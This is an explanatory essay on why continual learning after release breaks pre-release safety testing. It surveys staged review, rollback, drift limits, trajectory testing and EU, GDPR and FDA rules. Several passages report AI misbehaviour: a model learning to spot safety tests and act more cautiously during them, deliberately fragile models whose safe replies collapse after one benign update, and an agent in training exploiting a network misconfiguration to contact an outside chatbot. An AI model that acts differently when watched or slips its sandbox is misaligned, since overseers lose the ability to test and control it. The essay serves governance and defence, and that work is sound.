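Today, a government institute testing a model before release normally tests the same weights that users will get, so its findings hold until the next version. Fazl Barez's commentary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes how this could stop being true.

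In his example, a coding assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object to its refusals, many turn out to be honest, and it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than in normal use. All of this could happen without anyone attacking the model.

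Some experimental evidence suggests that a model could stop refusing unsafe requests as it keeps changing. Peng and colleagues found that a few complaints about proper refusals were enough to make their reward model score unsafe answers above safe ones.

Developers do most safety testing and alignment training before release. In the 2026 slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan argues that both are too expensive to repeat continually. The difficulty depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how much each update changes them. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce about 263 million versions a year.

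Repeated tests can also end up in the model's training data. A developer can exclude its own test sessions, but it may not recognise tests that outside evaluators run from ordinary accounts.

These arguments apply most strongly to a model whose weights change while people are using it. Cursor instead released only checkpoints that had passed some tests. With this approach, only tests that finish within a few hours fit between updates.

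Computing power need not be the main obstacle to testing every version. A developer needs about 3,000 test replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one reply in 1,000. Testing every version this way would take about 5.3 million replies a year, just over 1% of the requests that Cursor's Tab handles in a day. Long agent tasks are harder to run on every version, as are tests that need human experts, such as assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

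### One harmless update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's inputs and outputs alone, however many are run, cannot guarantee how it will behave after its next update, even if the update data are harmless. Good results on such tests therefore don't justify testing less often, because the model may not continue to behave well after even a small update.

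Two models with different weights can produce identical outputs but change differently under the same update. A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same answers whether the weights are 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. If an update adds 0.1 to each weight, the first version multiplies its input by 6.71 and the second by 6.51. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the earlier answers. Large networks have far more weights than they need to produce their outputs, so the differences can be much bigger.

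The researchers also produced language models that passed the usual tests and then failed after one update using 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table shows percentages before and after that update.

| Measure | Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | Fragile Llama 3.2 3B | Fragile Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 97.5 → 97.3 | 95.4 → 8.5 | 94.8 → 4.4 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8 → 58.2 | 54.9 → 6.2 | 61.4 → 12.6 |
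| Recovery of supposedly forgotten facts | 0 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |

The trivia test measured honesty. The fragile models largely kept their general abilities, so their lower scores mostly reflect false answers rather than lost knowledge.

Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. The effect also depended on the update. With steps a tenth of the size, they could not produce a model that passed before the update and failed after it. After an update on school mathematics problems, the fragile models still gave safe replies to 92% and 85% of the same harmful requests. All the updates used supervised training, so the experiment does not show how often RL would trigger such a failure.

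The theorem rules out certifying a model's future behaviour from its present answers, but a developer can still test each new version before release. Testing one version in 30 and assuming the others are fine is much riskier. A customer who keeps training a tested model faces the same problem.

In a separate summary, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. A developer could check that behaviour in advance by making trial updates to copies of a checkpoint and testing the results. The mathematics problems had only a weak effect, which suggests that the trial data would have to resemble the data the model will actually learn from.

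### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short automatic test before every release | Sudden, common faults | Misses rare and gradual faults, and the model may adapt to the test |
| Full evaluation at set intervals | Slow decline and new dangerous abilities | Expensive, and out of date between rounds |
| Limit on total change from a tested version | Large shifts in behaviour | Restricts learning, and a small change can still do harm |
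| Staged release | Faults that appear only in real use | Delays each version and makes training data older |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it limits harm once someone finds a fault | Discards recent learning and cannot undo what an agent has already done |
| Readable memories in place of weight changes | Bad lessons that a reader can recognise | Someone has to check them, and notes teach some skills poorly |
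| Simulated long-term use | Problems that build up over many updates | Needs many training runs and realistic simulated users |

With full evaluations, a fault can go undetected for weeks. Suppose a developer starts a two-week evaluation once a month. On average, a new fault would appear about 15 days before the next evaluation starts, and the result would take another 14 days. By then, the developer would have released about 140 more versions.

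A limit on total change can shorten this delay by triggering an evaluation as soon as a large shift occurs. Oxford AIGI suggests keeping a deployed model within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it drifts too far. The developer should measure that distance from the last fully tested version, not from the latest release, and use requests that go beyond everyday tasks. A check limited to everyday tasks could have missed the failure of the fragile models, because their general abilities hardly changed.

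OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence for staged release. It reports that limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, and that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed them. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

Each stage delays the full release, though. If a version spends one day with staff and another with 1% of users, the developer could train nearly ten newer versions before everyone receives it. Most of the user data for those versions would come from a much older model.

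The speed of a rollback depends on how quickly someone decides to use it. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), described an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work, which is half of Cursor's update cycle. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

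After a rollback, the developer has to remove the faulty version's sessions from the training data. Otherwise, the next update could teach the model the same fault.

What a system has learned is easier to correct when it is stored in readable memory, because, according to Oxford AIGI, nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Changing the memory still changes how the system behaves, so the developer has to test the system even if its weights are fixed.

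### Testing where a model is heading

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), propose testing how a system's behaviour develops instead of examining one version. An evaluator would run many copies in a sandbox and let each learn from different simulated users, as it would after release. The evaluator would pause learning at regular intervals to test every copy, and could use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change, given its current state and the requests it is about to receive.

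Testing needs many runs, because copies of the same model can end up very differently, as they did in Kongsilp's simulated lives. If one run in ten goes badly, an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If each run simulates a fortnight with 67 updates, the full test takes over 1,900 updates, more than the product would receive in a year. This is more practical for a small adapter than for a large model.

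Prediction may also be impossible beyond a certain point. Tiny differences in weather grow until long-range forecasts become useless, and continual learning might work the same way. If each update enlarged the difference between two models by 10%, 67 updates would multiply it by nearly 600, whereas if each update reduced it by 10%, less than a thousandth would remain. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend looking for update rules that shrink such differences.

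A system could also settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour. A single test run can prove that a bad pattern exists, but testing cannot rule one out, however many runs go well. The proposal therefore includes two simpler controls. The developer could stop the system from learning beyond the point where predictions are reliable, and could automatically pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects trouble. The paper argues for this programme but does not test it.

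Other checks can run while people use the model. Chan suggests classifiers that screen its outputs and probes of its internal activity, which take less compute. She also suggests testing for consistency when the correct answer may change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan says that developers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning and that the methods probably won't be sufficient.

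Monitors can go out of date too. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor calibrated on the released model may miss failures that emerge as the model's reasoning changes. Barez hopes to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but researchers lack mature tools for tracking them through training.

### Fitting updates into staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. According to 日本時事新聞, each move to the next stage requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before staff use a model outside the isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying past coding sessions. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and outside organisations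 test the most capable models.

If every live update counted as a new model, 1,750 versions a year would need 3,500 reviews, or one every two and a half hours, which is too often for thorough human review.

Live RL also combines training with deployment. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it cannot yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. In live RL, however, a model produces its training data while working in users' real files and accounts. Even if that model passed its review, the version trained on the data has not yet passed one.

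A developer could instead review the update process, approving the data sources, the reward, the tests and the maximum change allowed from a fully tested version. Updates within those limits could go out after automatic tests, and any others would need a full review. This would make frequent updates practical, but most versions would go out without human review, so the automatic tests would have to be good.

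OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian rules, already ties some obligations to material changes in a model instead of version numbers. OpenAI will update a model's risk report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities and undermines the case for accepting its risks. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report, and it may run lighter tests when it releases a new version.

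Six months could include about 875 live updates. If each improved some dangerous ability by 0.1%, the compounded increase would be about 140%. OpenAI compares a model's capabilities with those at the last report update, so the six-monthly check should count the whole increase. But it considers a report update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Read literally, this exemption would always apply to a live loop that improved the model every few hours. The rule would need to distinguish a replacement model from another small update to the same model.

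OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier RL run. Live RL has no natural stopping point at which to renew that documentation, so the developer would have to set one, such as a date or a limit on total change to the model.

Outside evaluators would need continuing access as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This arrangement suits a changing model better than a single audit before release.

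### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and another for general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

Under Article 43 of the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. A recruitment tool could therefore adjust its rankings each month within documented limits without a new assessment, but learning to judge applicants from video would probably require one. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

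The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A customer's live RL would rarely use that much. For example, if a firm took a model with 100 billion weights that was originally trained with 10²⁵ operations, and trained it on 10,000 tasks a week of 100,000 tokens each, it would need about a century to reach the limit. The model could change a great deal before then.

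Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that if a model learns in use, training compute becomes a less reliable guide to its abilities and responsibility becomes harder to assign. In his example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have no way to detect it.

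Testing and oversight are easier for one shared model, because its developer chooses the reward and releases every update. They are hardest for a personal model that learns on the user's own computer, because the developer has the expertise but little control over the model.

### A precedent in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

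For example, a plan for software that finds fractures might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

Live RL could follow the same pattern, most easily in a narrow product. Tab has one job, so Cursor could specify in advance how often it may interrupt users and which coding tests it must pass. This is harder for a general assistant, because there is no complete list of its tasks and no agreed standard for judging many of its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal to run standard tests on medical devices as the devices learn, but think it would be infeasible to test a general-purpose system thoroughly after every step.

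### When users' work becomes training data

To update a model with RL from a thumbs up, the developer also needs the request and the answer, which may contain private code, medical details or a colleague's email. A user who lets an assistant read an email to draft a reply has not necessarily agreed to let the developer train on it, and the sender may not know about either use.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal basis for training on personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. People can withdraw consent and, in many circumstances, ask for their data to be erased. Removing a conversation's effect on the weights is much harder than deleting the stored text. To remove it exactly, the developer would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on the conversation and repeat every later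 update without it. After six months, that could mean repeating 875 updates.

Unlearning methods try to suppress the information instead. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models regained removed knowledge after fine-tuning on related data. Live RL would keep training the model, so the information could return, and the developer would have to keep checking for it. A personal adapter avoids much of this problem because the developer can delete the whole adapter.

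Live RL has one privacy advantage. On-policy training uses data soon after collection, so a developer could delete each conversation within hours of the update. But replay, relabelling and restarts all require stored experience. Oxford AIGI proposes detailed logs of what a model learned, which would help investigators trace a fault but could preserve information users wanted deleted. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual models could also raise privacy concerns.

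Letting people opt out also changes what the model learns. If banks and hospitals refuse to share their sessions while hobbyists agree, training will favour what hobbyists want. The developer will also have less evidence of how each update affects banks and hospitals, so it will need to test the model separately on their kind of work, using invented records or data they have agreed to provide.
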